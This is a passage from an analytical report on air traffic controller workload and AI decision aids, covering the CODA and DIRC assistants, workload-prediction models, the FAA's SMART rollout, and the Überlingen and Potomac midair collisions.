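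Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers coordinate differently depending on who is working the next sector. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, they leave more unsaid and use shortcuts that move aircraft through faster and with less fuel. With someone unfamiliar or newly qualified, they state their intentions and work more formally. They still have some confidence in that colleague because they trust the institution that trained and tested that person. Controllers also watch how busy their colleagues are to judge when to ask for something.

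Controllers learn when a tool is likely to be wrong and check it against other sources when in doubt. One controller in the 2025 study said at least half of the potential conflicts a tool showed were never conflicts. Another said 90 percent of what a tool did was "spot on". Both could be right even about the same tool, because conflicts are rare enough that a tool can be right most of the time even if half of the conflicts it shows are false.

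Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an AI tool need not be perfect if controllers can recognise when to doubt it. Their 2026 paper considers two likely uses, in which an agent either controls a sector under a controller's supervision or recommends actions to a controller who remains in charge. In either case, the agent would have to fit the teamwork, coordination and mutual adjustment within a watch.

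The first use raises problems that a good safety record in one sector would not solve. The controller of the adjacent sector would need to know whether to call the agent or its supervisor. The agent might also miss an unspoken arrangement that two controllers have used for years, because it isn't in any flight plan. If developers then update the agent, controllers may have to relearn how it behaves. Supervisors would also get less practice controlling traffic, and British controllers must do at least 14 hours of it a month to keep their qualification.

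These studies explain how trust works in everyday coordination and suggest what to test, but they don't measure how often controllers take shortcuts or whether familiar partners make fewer errors. Familiarity could also do harm if partners leave something unsaid and each assumes something different.

### An assistant with its own list of tasks

CODA, a European research project, has tried to show at each moment whether a controller or a digital assistant has a given task. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's rules and display. The assistant may help with routine work such as changing an aircraft's transponder code or preparing a handoff. The controller alone handles separation, conflict resolution and every flight in a suspected conflict. The assistant may therefore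 help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not with one that keeps two aircraft apart.

The display has one column for the controller's tasks and another for the assistant's, and flight cards move between them. The assistant works in one of three modes.

| Mode | How a task moves to the assistant | How the controller keeps it or gets it back |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The controller assigns it | Assigns it back |
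| Proactive-Light | The assistant proposes it and the controller approves | Rejects the proposal or does nothing |
| Proactive-Strong | The assistant takes it and notifies the controller | Vetoes the transfer or reclaims the task before work on it starts |

A controller who does nothing keeps the task in Proactive-Light but loses it in Proactive-Strong, so one who misses a change of mode could be wrong about who has the task. The card's position should correct the mistake if the controller looks at it. Moving a card does not mean that anyone has done the task, because the assistant has no general authority to instruct pilots. Two controllers sharing a sector would also have to agree on which of them has each task in the controller's column.

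The assistant chooses its mode from scores for traffic, pending tasks and the controller's mental state. It rates each as 1, 2 or 3, both now and for the near future, and calculates

score = (weight now × rating now) + (weight ahead × predicted rating).

The two weights sum to 1, and the highest of the three scores counts. With equal weights, medium traffic now and heavy traffic ahead give a score of (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 3) = 2.5. If the thresholds are 2.2 for Proactive-Light and 2.8 for Proactive-Strong (invented values), the assistant enters Proactive-Light and starts proposing tasks. The score must stay above the threshold for a minimum time, and the thresholds for stepping down are lower, so the mode does not keep switching back and forth.

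These thresholds are fixed rules, but a separate system rates mental state by estimating conditions such as fatigue and stress from bodily signals and behaviour. The assistant can enter Proactive-Strong only when that estimate is reliable. If it becomes unreliable, the published rules move the assistant down a mode, even from Proactive-Light to Manual. A loose sensor could return tasks to a controller during a traffic peak. In workshops, controllers wanted to see mode changes about five or six minutes ahead, but a change caused by a sensor fault would come without that warning.

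Eight experienced instructors, three student controllers and two engineering students took part in three workshops on the design. The clearest objection came in the final workshop, where two of the instructors said the prototype's five-second limit for vetoing a transfer was "much too short" and preferred 10 or 15 seconds. The Washington controller who took about six seconds to respond to a conflict alert because he was finishing a radio exchange would have missed a five-second limit. The participants also wanted to be able to reclaim a task at any time before the assistant began it.

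A longer limit doesn't help if the assistant misinterprets why a task is still open. Veyrié and colleagues give the example of a controller who deliberately delays an instruction to keep several options open for the order of arrivals. The assistant may detect only that the task is unfinished. A human partner who overheard the controller's phone call would know to leave the task alone, but the controller has to stop and take it back from the assistant, which uses up some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

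The study collected opinions to improve the design and did not measure effects on workload, response time or errors. The small groups helped find faults, such as the short veto period, but they can't show how often controllers would lose track of a task in heavy traffic. A simulation could test this by asking controllers at random moments who holds each task, and by including some transfers they should reject.

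### LOKI's digital controller

In its four-year LOKI project, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed DIRC, a "digital air traffic controller" that can carry out certain tasks itself and coordinate with the human controller on who does what. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations the two together handled up to 25 percent more traffic than the sector's current maximum.

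This is the most direct claim that sharing work with an AI assistant increases capacity. But "up to" describes the best result, and DLR's announcement gives no average, number of controllers, comparison with two human controllers, or figures for workload or errors. It also does not explain how DIRC hands a task back. The result suggests that a controller and DIRC can divide work efficiently when the system functions, but it does not show how safely they would cope with a misunderstanding or a failure.

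The amount of coordination would depend largely on how the controller and DIRC divide the work. Suppose a sector has 20 aircraft, and DIRC takes full charge of 8 while the controller keeps 12. Of the 190 possible pairs, 96 would include one aircraft from each group, so about half of the possible conflicts would need coordination between the controller and DIRC. Giving DIRC a type of task instead, such as accepting handoffs for all 20 aircraft, would avoid splitting the traffic this way, but the controller would have to know which aircraft DIRC had accepted and on what terms.

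A DIRC failure could leave the controller with more aircraft than the normal limit, as with other tools that let a sector take extra traffic. Before taking over, the controller would also have to find out which tasks DIRC had finished, which it had only started, and what it had agreed with neighbouring sectors.

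## Tools that balance load between sectors and over time

Conflict alerts, probes and digital assistants deal with aircraft that are already in a sector or about to enter it. Load-balancing tools operate hours earlier, when traffic managers can still delay or reroute flights and supervisors can rearrange sectors and staff. Older tools follow fixed rules, while the FAA's SMART platform uses machine learning.

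If a load-balancing plan works, the controller at the radar screen gets steadier traffic without having to read an alert or check a proposal. Most of the added work falls on the people who make the plan, but controllers do some of it and have to cope when the forecast is wrong.

### From traffic to expected workload

A load-balancing tool predicts which flights will be in each sector and when, using schedules, flight plans, current positions and weather. It converts that traffic into expected workload and compares it with the sector's capacity, the most traffic its controllers can handle in a given period. If the forecast exceeds capacity, a traffic manager or supervisor chooses a remedy. Delaying a flight on the ground moves its load later, and rerouting it moves the load to another sector. Splitting the sector shares the load between two teams, if a second team is available. The tool must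 repeat the forecast after each change, because a reroute that relieves one sector can overload another.

The estimate can rest on the aircraft count alone. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning*, cite an en route simulation by Hah and colleagues that produced the formula

workload rating = 0.306 × number of aircraft − 3.373.

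This gives a rating of about 2.7 for 20 aircraft and 5.8 for 30, but a negative rating for 11 or fewer, so it can apply only to fairly busy sectors.

A count also treats all aircraft alike. Suppose a cruising aircraft takes 40 seconds of a controller's time and a climbing or descending one takes 90. Forty aircraft then take about 27 minutes if all are cruising, and about 43 minutes if half are climbing or descending. Engineers can estimate such weights from controllers' ratings, but Pang and colleagues point out two difficulties. Features such as traffic density and potential conflicts rise together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Controllers also change their methods as traffic builds, for example by refusing shortcuts, so an aircraft may take less of their time in a busy hour than in a quiet one.

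Machine-learning models can capture relations that fixed weights miss, but their accuracy means little unless the workload figures they learn from are sound. In early work, Chatterji and Sridhar trained a neural network to sort traffic into low, medium and high workload, which they had defined by aircraft count, with boundaries at 7 and 17. A network could score well on this test without learning anything about workload beyond the count.

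### A predictor trained on controllers' ratings

Pang and colleagues trained their model on workload ratings from six retired controllers, who handled simulated arrivals into Phoenix in three 25-minute runs. The first run had up to 6 aircraft at a time and the second up to 21. The third kept the heavy traffic and added turbulence, a lost radio contact, a change of runway and an aircraft short of fuel. In each run, the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 after 3, 12 and 21 minutes.

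The model represents the traffic as a graph, in which each point is an aircraft and each line carries the distance between two of them. To combine horizontal distance d, in miles, with vertical distance h, in feet, it uses

distance = √(d² + (s × h)²),

where s is 0.005 when both aircraft are at or below 29,000 feet, so 1,000 feet of height counts as 5 miles. Two aircraft 12 miles and 1,000 feet apart are therefore 13 "miles" apart in the graph.

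Each layer of the neural network then calculates new numbers for every aircraft:

H′ = σ(ÂHW).

H holds the current numbers for the aircraft, Â the relations between them, and W the weights that training adjusts. The function σ sets negative results to zero. Multiplying by Â mixes each aircraft's numbers with those of the others, which lets the estimate depend on how the traffic is arranged. A second network adjusts W from one snapshot to the next, over 36 snapshots taken 5 seconds apart, so the model can respond to how the traffic has developed during the past three minutes.

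The table shows how often each method predicted the exact rating.

| Method | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Heavy traffic with unusual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, aircraft count only | 30.6% | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| Linear formula, count and separation | 33.1% | 38.3% | 35.0% |
| Graph network without memory | 40.4% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| Graph network with memory | 54.5% | 74.0% | 69.5% |

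The full model predicted ratings correctly about twice as often as the count alone. Adding the distances between aircraft improved the linear formula only slightly, while tracking the traffic over time improved the network much more. The comparison did not include a program that always predicts the most common rating, which might also have scored fairly well because some ratings were much more common than others.

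These percentages rest on little evidence: six controllers gave three ratings in each of three runs, for at most 54 ratings. Pang and colleagues filled in the values between ratings and moved the three-minute window forward 5 seconds at a time. This produced hundreds of examples from each run, but neighbouring examples share 35 of their 36 snapshots. They also had to correct the original ratings because the quality was poor.

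The researchers added a method called conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible workload ratings instead of one, and aimed for sets that would contain the true rating 95 percent of the time. The sets typically held about five of the seven ratings. A range that wide, such as 2 to 6, would give a supervisor little help in deciding whether to open another sector. Even so, in heavy traffic the sets contained the true rating less often than intended. The method also assumes that the data used to set it up resemble the data it is later applied to. A statistical test in the paper strongly rejected that assumption in all three scenarios, although the researchers interpreted the result as support for it.

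The model estimates current workload from the last three minutes of data, but a traffic manager needs an estimate for hours ahead. The model outperforms an aircraft count largely because it uses the positions and movements of individual aircraft, which are especially hard to forecast. At 480 knots, a flight running one minute late is 8 nautical miles behind its predicted position, which is enough to create or remove a conflict. Several hours ahead, a tool may be able to predict little more than a sector's aircraft count and its rough mix of level and climbing traffic.

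### When a forecast justifies action

Even with a good forecast of aircraft counts, the manager cannot be sure whether a sector will be overloaded. In a hypothetical example, a sector can handle 40 aircraft an hour and the tool forecasts 42, with a standard error of 4. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of an overload is about 69 percent. With a forecast of 38, it is about 31 percent.

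Suppose the manager can prevent the overload by delaying flights on the ground by a total of 60 minutes. An overload would cause 150 minutes of delay, because controllers would have to put aircraft into holding patterns at short notice. Acting is worthwhile when the chance of an overload exceeds 60/150, or 40 percent. With a forecast of 42, waiting would cause about 104 minutes of delay on average, so the manager should act, but with a forecast of 38 the average falls to about 46 minutes and waiting is better.

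Each decision will turn out badly in 31 percent of cases. With a forecast of 42, this means the manager delays flights that the sector could have handled, and with a forecast of 38, it means controllers get more traffic than they can comfortably manage. The calculation leaves out the danger that an overloaded controller will make a mistake. Including it would justify acting at a lower probability of overload, which would cause more unnecessary delays.

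The manager could instead wait an hour for a better forecast. By then, some of the flights may have taken off, and controllers would have to slow, turn or hold them in the air instead of delaying them at the gate. The extra instructions would add back some of the workload that the manager hoped to prevent.

Uncertainty also increases the number of flights the manager has to delay. Lowering the forecast from 42 to 40 would still leave a 50 percent chance of an overload. To reduce that chance to about 10 percent, the manager has to move seven flights, which lowers the forecast to 35. If the standard error were 2 instead of 4, moving five would be enough. Machine learning that reduced the error could therefore help even if the average forecast stayed the same.

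### Splitting and merging sectors

A supervisor who has another team available can split the sector instead of delaying flights. Suppose 40 aircraft an hour take 75 seconds of work each, which fills 50 minutes of one team's hour. After an even split, each team has 25 minutes of work. If 24 of the flights cross the new boundary and each handoff takes 10 seconds of each team's time, each team gains another 4 minutes. The total rises from 50 to 58 minutes, but each team has only 29.

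When a supervisor splits a sector, the new team needs a briefing on the aircraft, the instructions given to them and any agreements with neighbouring sectors. Suppose this takes 3 minutes of the first controller's attention. If traffic already fills 9 minutes out of every 10, the controller has 12 minutes of work to do in 10. If the supervisor splits the sector earlier, when traffic fills only 6 minutes, the total is 9. An accurate traffic forecast can therefore help prevent the overload without delaying any flights. If the forecast is wrong, the supervisor may call someone back from a break for a peak that never comes. Merging the sectors later requires another briefing, and one team then has to follow the traffic of both.

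Dynamic sector configuration uses software to compare many ways of grouping blocks of airspace and propose the one that best suits the forecast. With ten blocks in a row, there are 512 ways to divide them into sectors of adjacent blocks. A computer can score all of them quickly. But those divisions include 55 different sectors, and controllers would have to know the routes, boundaries and usual conflicts of any they might work. A center could keep this manageable by approving a small number of arrangements, but it would give up some of the improvement in workload balance.

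### Agreement and replanning

Traffic managers, supervisors and controllers each know something that the others may not. The traffic manager sees the demand on neighbouring sectors. The supervisor knows who is qualified, who is due a break and whether a second team is available. The controller may know that pilots are avoiding a storm cell and that the official capacity of 40 is unrealistic for the next hour. Leaving any of them out means less discussion, but someone else may have to fix the resulting plan.

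After a local facility accepts a SMART reroute, it goes to the airline, which can also accept or refuse it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). The airline's dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground, would handle the change. By Delta Air Lines' count, Atlanta-area facilities accepted 50 of 58 recommendations (86 percent).

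That figure indicates how much reviewing was done, but not how long it took. Suppose the FAA's specialists, the national command center and the local facility each spend 2 minutes on a recommendation. Reviewing all 58 would then take nearly six hours of staff time, including 48 minutes on the eight that the facilities declined. A reroute does not have to add to a sector controller's work if the flight is still at the gate, because the new route arrives as part of an ordinary flight plan. If the aircraft is already flying, a controller has to read out the new route, check the pilot's reply and coordinate with any sector that expected the aircraft on its old route.

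The manager may have to reconsider the plan with each new forecast. If the forecast falls from 42 to 37, the manager has to decide whether to release the delayed flights. A manager who always imposed delays above 40 and lifted them below it would change the plan twice if the forecast went from 41 to 39 and back, even though these changes are well within the error of 4. Imposing delays at 42 and lifting them only at 37 would avoid most of these reversals, but some flights would wait longer than necessary. SMART updates its forecasts and recommendations continuously, which is useful when weather moves quickly, but someone has to decide which updates are large enough to pass on.

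### Extra traffic

A provider can use a better forecast to protect controllers or to admit more flights. In the hypothetical sector, reducing the standard error from 4 to 2 lets the manager plan for 37 aircraft an hour instead of 35 without increasing the chance of an overload. If the manager takes the two extra flights, controllers handle about 6 percent more traffic in an average hour, but overloads will tend to be smaller. If the manager keeps the plan at 35, the chance of an overload falls below 1 percent.

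The FAA plans to use at least part of the gain for more traffic. Its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, lists capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and advanced air mobility, which includes electric air taxis. Simulations at NASA and DLR also found that controllers could handle more traffic with better tools, but those tools helped with work at the radar screen. SMART doesn't reduce the time a controller needs for each aircraft, so each flight added to a sector adds its full workload.

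This may matter first for weather. The FAA's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that better weather information shows some flights can go ahead when the older system would have ruled them out. Airlines can then use a route that would have been closed, but its controllers have to handle more traffic close to a storm. If the storm moves into the route, they have to find new paths for more aircraft in less airspace.

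### The FAA's SMART platform

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volume and controller staffing. It forecasts demand and capacity, identifies likely bottlenecks, and suggests routes and departure times. It can plan from hours to weeks ahead, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. SMART is part of a larger project to replace the FAA's old flow management system. In June 2026, Air Space Intelligence, which already made software for airline dispatchers, won a 12-year contract worth about $875 million for both SMART and the replacement system.

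The FAA began limited use of the tool on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's Reagan and Dulles airports and Baltimore/Washington. It added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October. According to AVweb, the agency announced on 10 November that it was expanding the tool to all 22 en route centers. The announcement came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, as 24 House Democrats pointed out in a letter to FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford.

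Bedford told Congress on 1 December that airlines and others had asked to test SMART on routes outside the capital region. MeriTalk reported that, when asked which benchmarks had shown it was ready to expand, he named none, but said that it was separate from controllers' systems and that a safety officer was part of the effort. The separation limits the direct harm from a bad forecast, but it isn't evidence of how accurate the forecasts are or how much traffic a sector will receive when they are wrong.

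The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not judge its effect on controllers, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* reported that lawmakers, citing several sources, wrote that frontline safety workers had learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. These accounts are second-hand, but they fit the union's statement. Controllers who had no part in the tests had little chance to point out, for instance, that a route looks empty on the forecast because they keep it free for aircraft avoiding storms.

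The lawmakers' November letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after SMART's expansion. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA attributed the stop to a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

### Announced and measured benefits

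Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that SMART would "reduce stress on air traffic controllers" as well as delays and ticket prices. The figures the FAA and Delta have given are about flights and recommendations.

| Effect | Announced benefit | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time and fuel | Fewer delays and less fuel burned | Average saving of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons on 180 flights by 10 November |
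| Use by facilities | Better-informed planning decisions | 50 of 58 recommendations accepted in the Atlanta area |
| Controllers' workload | Less stress and more attention for safety | None |
| Capacity | Room for new operators | None |

The 180 flights average fewer than four a day over the first 50 days, and their total saving is about 30 hours of flying. Both figures are very small for the whole country, as one might expect of a limited trial. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) reports that the FAA did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with.

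The time a tool appears to save can depend heavily on the comparison used. AviationPros' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* reports a Department of Transportation example in which a cargo flight from Tampa to Dallas took a shorter route and arrived 12 minutes early. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reports an FAA example in which a flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. If this was the same flight, both figures could be right, because it might have arrived 30 minutes late without the change. The 12 minutes would then be measured against the schedule, and the 42 minutes against the estimated arrival time without the tool.

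Shorter flight times also don't reliably indicate lower workload. A shorter flight spends less time under control, but it may pass through a busier sector. The FAA would have to compare overloaded periods, late sector splits and airborne holds on days with SMART and similar days without it to find out whether the tool helps controllers. It would also need the total number of flights in each sector, because low demand alone could reduce overloads.

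Forecasts are hard to check once people act on them. If SMART predicts 42 aircraft, the manager moves five flights and 37 arrive, the forecast may have been right or the sector may never have been at risk. A model later trained on the recorded 37 may also underestimate the demand that managers had to reduce. A shadow trial avoids both problems for the new tool, because nobody acts on its forecasts. Measures taken using the older system still affect traffic during the trial, so the developers have to record those too.

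### Staffing to match the workload

Austria's Austro Control applies a similar loop to controllers through its performance and fatigue indices. In the CANSO article, Trampitsch-Vink describes a wider move toward indicators that combine task and airspace complexity with time at the position, time since the last break, time of day and recent workload. A provider can get all of these from schedules and traffic records without attaching sensors to controllers. Such an index still describes how a typical person would feel, but a supervisor may know that a particular controller slept badly.

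Trampitsch-Vink recommends testing planning tools on large sets of past data and then running them alongside live operations before anyone acts on their output. She says supervisors should see how reliable the incoming data are, so they know when to override the tool, and developers should be able to return quickly to an earlier version. She also wants controllers and supervisors to take part in the design from the first day. The FAA, by contrast, was already using SMART to reroute flights while validating it, and the controllers' union was not involved. The CANSO article that describes her recommendations and Austro Control's practice gives no figures for overloads, errors or fatigue, so it doesn't show that the Austrian approach has produced better results.

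The FAA's 2026 workforce plan aims to raise the average productive time in an eight-hour shift from four hours to five, according to CBS News' *Illinois senators blast FAA administrator for holding air traffic controller raises "hostage"*. If productive time means time spent handling traffic, this would give supervisors more people to open extra sectors at a peak. Each controller would also handle traffic for 25 percent longer per shift on average, and Austro Control's studies link long periods of complex traffic without adequate breaks to fatigue and errors. An index like the Austrian one could help a supervisor decide who should rest first, but only if another controller is free to take over. WWNO reported in September that the FAA was still thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing.

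## Two midair collisions: Überlingen 2002 and Washington 2025

Air traffic controllers in Zurich and Washington had conflict alert systems when aircraft under their control collided in 2002 and 2025. Both systems applied fixed rules rather than machine learning. In Zurich, maintenance work had cut off the visual alert. In Washington, the alert worked, and the controller questioned one of the two crews six seconds after the alert began.

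### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels and a Tupolev 154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona collided at night near Überlingen, in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Germany had delegated control of that airspace to the Swiss control center in Zurich.

According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), one controller was handling the Zurich center's entire airspace. A second controller had gone to rest 20 minutes earlier, leaving only one assistant to help, who was not qualified to control traffic. Zurich's controllers had worked this way on quiet nights for years, and their managers tolerated it.

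The controller had very little traffic. The Boeing and the Tupolev were the only aircraft on his main frequency, and a delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen on another. He handled the Airbus from the next workstation, rolling his chair between the two workstations. Both screens showed the converging aircraft, but at different scales.

That night, technicians were changing the computer systems to introduce new sector boundaries. They had moved the controller to a backup radar mode, which had no visual conflict alert and did not automatically match new radar targets with flight plans. They had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighboring centers. The backup telephone then failed, and the controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus.

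| Time before collision | What the tools showed | What the controller was doing | Who else could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min 21 s | Both aircraft at 36,000 feet, 64 nautical miles apart | Answering the Tupolev's first call, without noticing the conflict | The second controller, had he been in the room |
| 2 min 8 s | An alert in the neighbouring Karlsruhe center, none in Zurich | Occupied with the Airbus | Karlsruhe's controllers, who started calling 12 seconds later |
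| 50 s | Traffic warnings in both cockpits | About to notice the conflict | Both crews, by looking for the other aircraft |
| 43 s | No alert in Zurich | Telling the Tupolev to descend | The Tupolev's crew, who began to descend |
| 36 s | Cockpit instructions for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb | Finishing his instruction | Both crews, by following the cockpit instructions |
| 32 s | An audible alert in Zurich that nobody heard | About to repeat his instruction | The assistant, by pointing out the alert |
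| 13 s | A radio report from the Boeing that it was descending | Dealing with the Airbus again | The Tupolev's crew, by climbing |

The visual alert would probably have prevented the accident. Zurich's audible alert, which sounded when aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other, came 32 seconds before the collision. The visual alert normally appeared two minutes earlier, so it would have given the controller about two and a half minutes' warning. The BFU calculated that an instruction for a normal descent had to come at least 1 minute 43 seconds before the collision to preserve the required separation. The controller would therefore have had about 50 seconds to notice the alert, identify the aircraft and give the instruction.

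Investigators established that the visual alert was unavailable and inferred that, had it been working, the controller would have seen it and acted in time. The inference is reasonable because the alert would have appeared on both of his screens and one short instruction would have resolved the conflict.

The controller had also been working alone during an earlier loss of separation, in May 2001. The BFU saw a parallel with the accident because nobody was there to catch a mistake either time, and it considered both cases evidence of the conflict alert's value. After the 2001 incident, the Swiss provider added a scale bar to the radar screens to help controllers judge distances, but the backup mode also lacked this feature.

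The controller knew that the backup mode required a larger separation between aircraft, but did not know every function it disabled. A memorandum announced the mode without stating explicitly that the visual alert would be unavailable, and neither night-shift controller had read the written instructions. Most of the Zurich controllers whom investigators interviewed were not fully familiar with which functions were unavailable in backup mode. A controller who doesn't know that an alert is off may take its absence to mean that there is no conflict.

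### The neighbouring center's alert

Karlsruhe's alert came 25 seconds before the last moment when a normal descent could have preserved full separation. Its controllers started calling Zurich with 13 seconds left, so a working telephone would probably not have preserved that separation. But it could have alerted the Zurich controller to the conflict about a minute before he noticed it himself, which might well have been enough to prevent the collision.

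Karlsruhe's controllers tried eleven times to reach Zurich by telephone. Technicians restored the main telephone system 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody told the Zurich controller that he could use it again. Three more calls from Karlsruhe then went unanswered.

The neighbouring controllers in Karlsruhe had a correct alert more than two minutes before the collision but no effective way to use it. They could also have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich before acting outside their own airspace, and investigators could not determine whether either crew was listening to that frequency. The BFU judged that a broadcast would have confused everyone involved and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

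### Two opposite instructions

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The two units coordinate their instructions so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Here, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb just as the controller finished telling them to descend.

The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS had commanded a climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction to descend seven seconds after the TCAS command, and the crew continued down. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their TCAS command.

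Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, simulated the encounter and found that the first TCAS instructions would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Instead, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, and both aircraft descended.

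The controller did not know about the TCAS instructions. No automatic link sent them to the ground, so he depended on the crews to report them. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after their first instruction to descend, but the Airbus crew called on the other frequency at the same time, and he missed the report. His radar picture updated every 12 seconds and first clearly showed the Boeing's descent 8 seconds before the collision.

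He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The BFU thought his working conditions may have contributed to the mistake, but could not establish why he made it.

A louder conflict alert would have added little at this stage, when the controller needed to know what TCAS had instructed the crews to do. The audible alert came 11 seconds after he started his first instruction. If he had heard it, it would have warned him of a conflict he was already trying to resolve, and might have encouraged him to repeat the same instruction.

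The pilots also needed one clear rule about which instruction to follow. International rules gave them discretion, and the Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision. The BFU concluded that TCAS could work only if crews always followed it. An updated version of the TCAS software, in development before the accident, would have reversed the instructions during the descent, but this would have helped only if the Boeing's crew had followed the new instruction.

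Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, rebuilt the timeline from the perspectives of the controller and both crews. This is useful because none of them had all the information in the table. The BFU named the controller's late response and the Tupolev's descent against TCAS as immediate causes. The systemic causes it named were the poor integration of TCAS into aviation rules and the Swiss provider's failure to staff workstations properly at night. The provider, Skyguide, accepted criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

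### Washington, 29 January 2025

A US Army Black Hawk helicopter and PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport, collided over the Potomac River at night, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes a controller with far more traffic than the one in Zurich. He was working two combined positions, local control for airplanes using the runways and helicopter control for helicopters near the airport.

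Ninety seconds before the collision, the controller had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, five of them helicopters. In the last three minutes he transmitted about once every eight seconds, compared with once every 13 seconds earlier. He spent 72 of the last 120 seconds talking or listening to pilots, which left 48 seconds for any task he couldn't do while using the radio.

Flight 5342 was heading for runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead, because airplanes were waiting to take off from runway 1. The new approach path crossed a helicopter route along the river.

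| Time before collision | What the tools showed | What the controller was doing | Who else could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 57 s | No conflict alert for the pair | Telling the helicopter about the airplane, then approving visual separation | The helicopter's crew, by identifying the right airplane |
| 26 s | A conflict alert in the tower | Finishing other radio work | The assistant controller and supervisor |
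| 20 s | The alert still sounding, and a traffic warning in the airplane | Asking the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight | The airplane's crew, with little information about the danger |
| 17 s | The alert still active | Telling the helicopter to pass behind the jet | The helicopter's crew, who did not hear the full instruction |
| 15 s | The alert still active | Approving visual separation again | The helicopter's crew, by finding the airplane |
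| 7 s | The alert stopped | About to answer another airplane | Both crews, if they saw each other |

Under visual separation, pilots keep clear of another aircraft by watching it, with no fixed minimum distance. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight when flight 5342 was 6.5 nautical miles away and was one of several points of light to the south. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the flight and was probably looking at another airplane.

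The aircraft were closing at about 200 knots, which suggests they were about 1.4 nautical miles (1.6 statute miles) apart when the alert began. Six seconds later, the controller asked about the right conflict. But FAA rules call for a safety alert when a controller recognises that two aircraft are dangerously close. In a safety alert, the controller tells the pilot where the traffic is and, if feasible, which way to turn or climb, with the word "immediately".

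The instructor pilot could answer the controller's question without changing course. The controller then told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, which required a maneuver, but someone in the helicopter pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the crucial words. The instructor pilot again reported an aircraft in sight. The alert stopped eight seconds later and did not start again until the collision.

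The controller never warned flight 5342 about the helicopter. He told investigators that he had meant to, but expected the jet to land before the helicopter reached its path. The rules required him to tell the airplane's crew that the paths were converging and that the helicopter was using visual separation. The NTSB concluded that safety alerts to both crews could have led them to avoid the collision.

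### Why the tower combined the two positions

Under the tower's procedures, helicopter control should normally have been a separate position at that time of day, but the supervisor could combine it with local control. The positions had been separate for only about 1 hour and 20 minutes that day. The supervisor said he had enough people on duty to separate them. Three certified controllers were on break.

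Controllers had practical reasons to combine the positions. One preferred combining them in light helicopter traffic because it avoided the "back and forth" between two people and gave him a fuller picture. Another also liked the reduced coordination, but said that separate positions provided a second person watching, less crowded radio frequencies and more capacity for a sudden increase in helicopters. A third warned that one person had to keep dividing attention between airplanes and helicopters.

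The traffic figures show why both views are reasonable. With seven airplanes and five helicopters, 35 of the 66 possible pairs of aircraft consist of an airplane and a helicopter. If different controllers had handled the two groups, more than half of the possible conflicts would have involved both controllers. But neither would have had to handle all 12 aircraft, and the helicopter controller's main task would have been to keep helicopters away from airplanes.

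The controller working the combined positions also used separate radio frequencies for airplanes and helicopters, so the crews could hear the controller but not each other. Pilots therefore sometimes called at the same time, as they did in Zurich, where the controller also worked two frequencies. The NTSB recommended that the FAA study a common frequency for combined positions. Crews would know more about each other's plans but would also have to listen to more radio traffic.

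The supervisor underestimated the traffic. He said that in the last hour the tower had been handling "one helicopter at a time", but the recordings show three to five during the final 20 minutes. On scales from 1 to 5, he rated traffic volume 3 and complexity 2. The controller rated volume 4 and complexity 3 or 4, and said he had started to feel a little overwhelmed 10 to 15 minutes before the accident.

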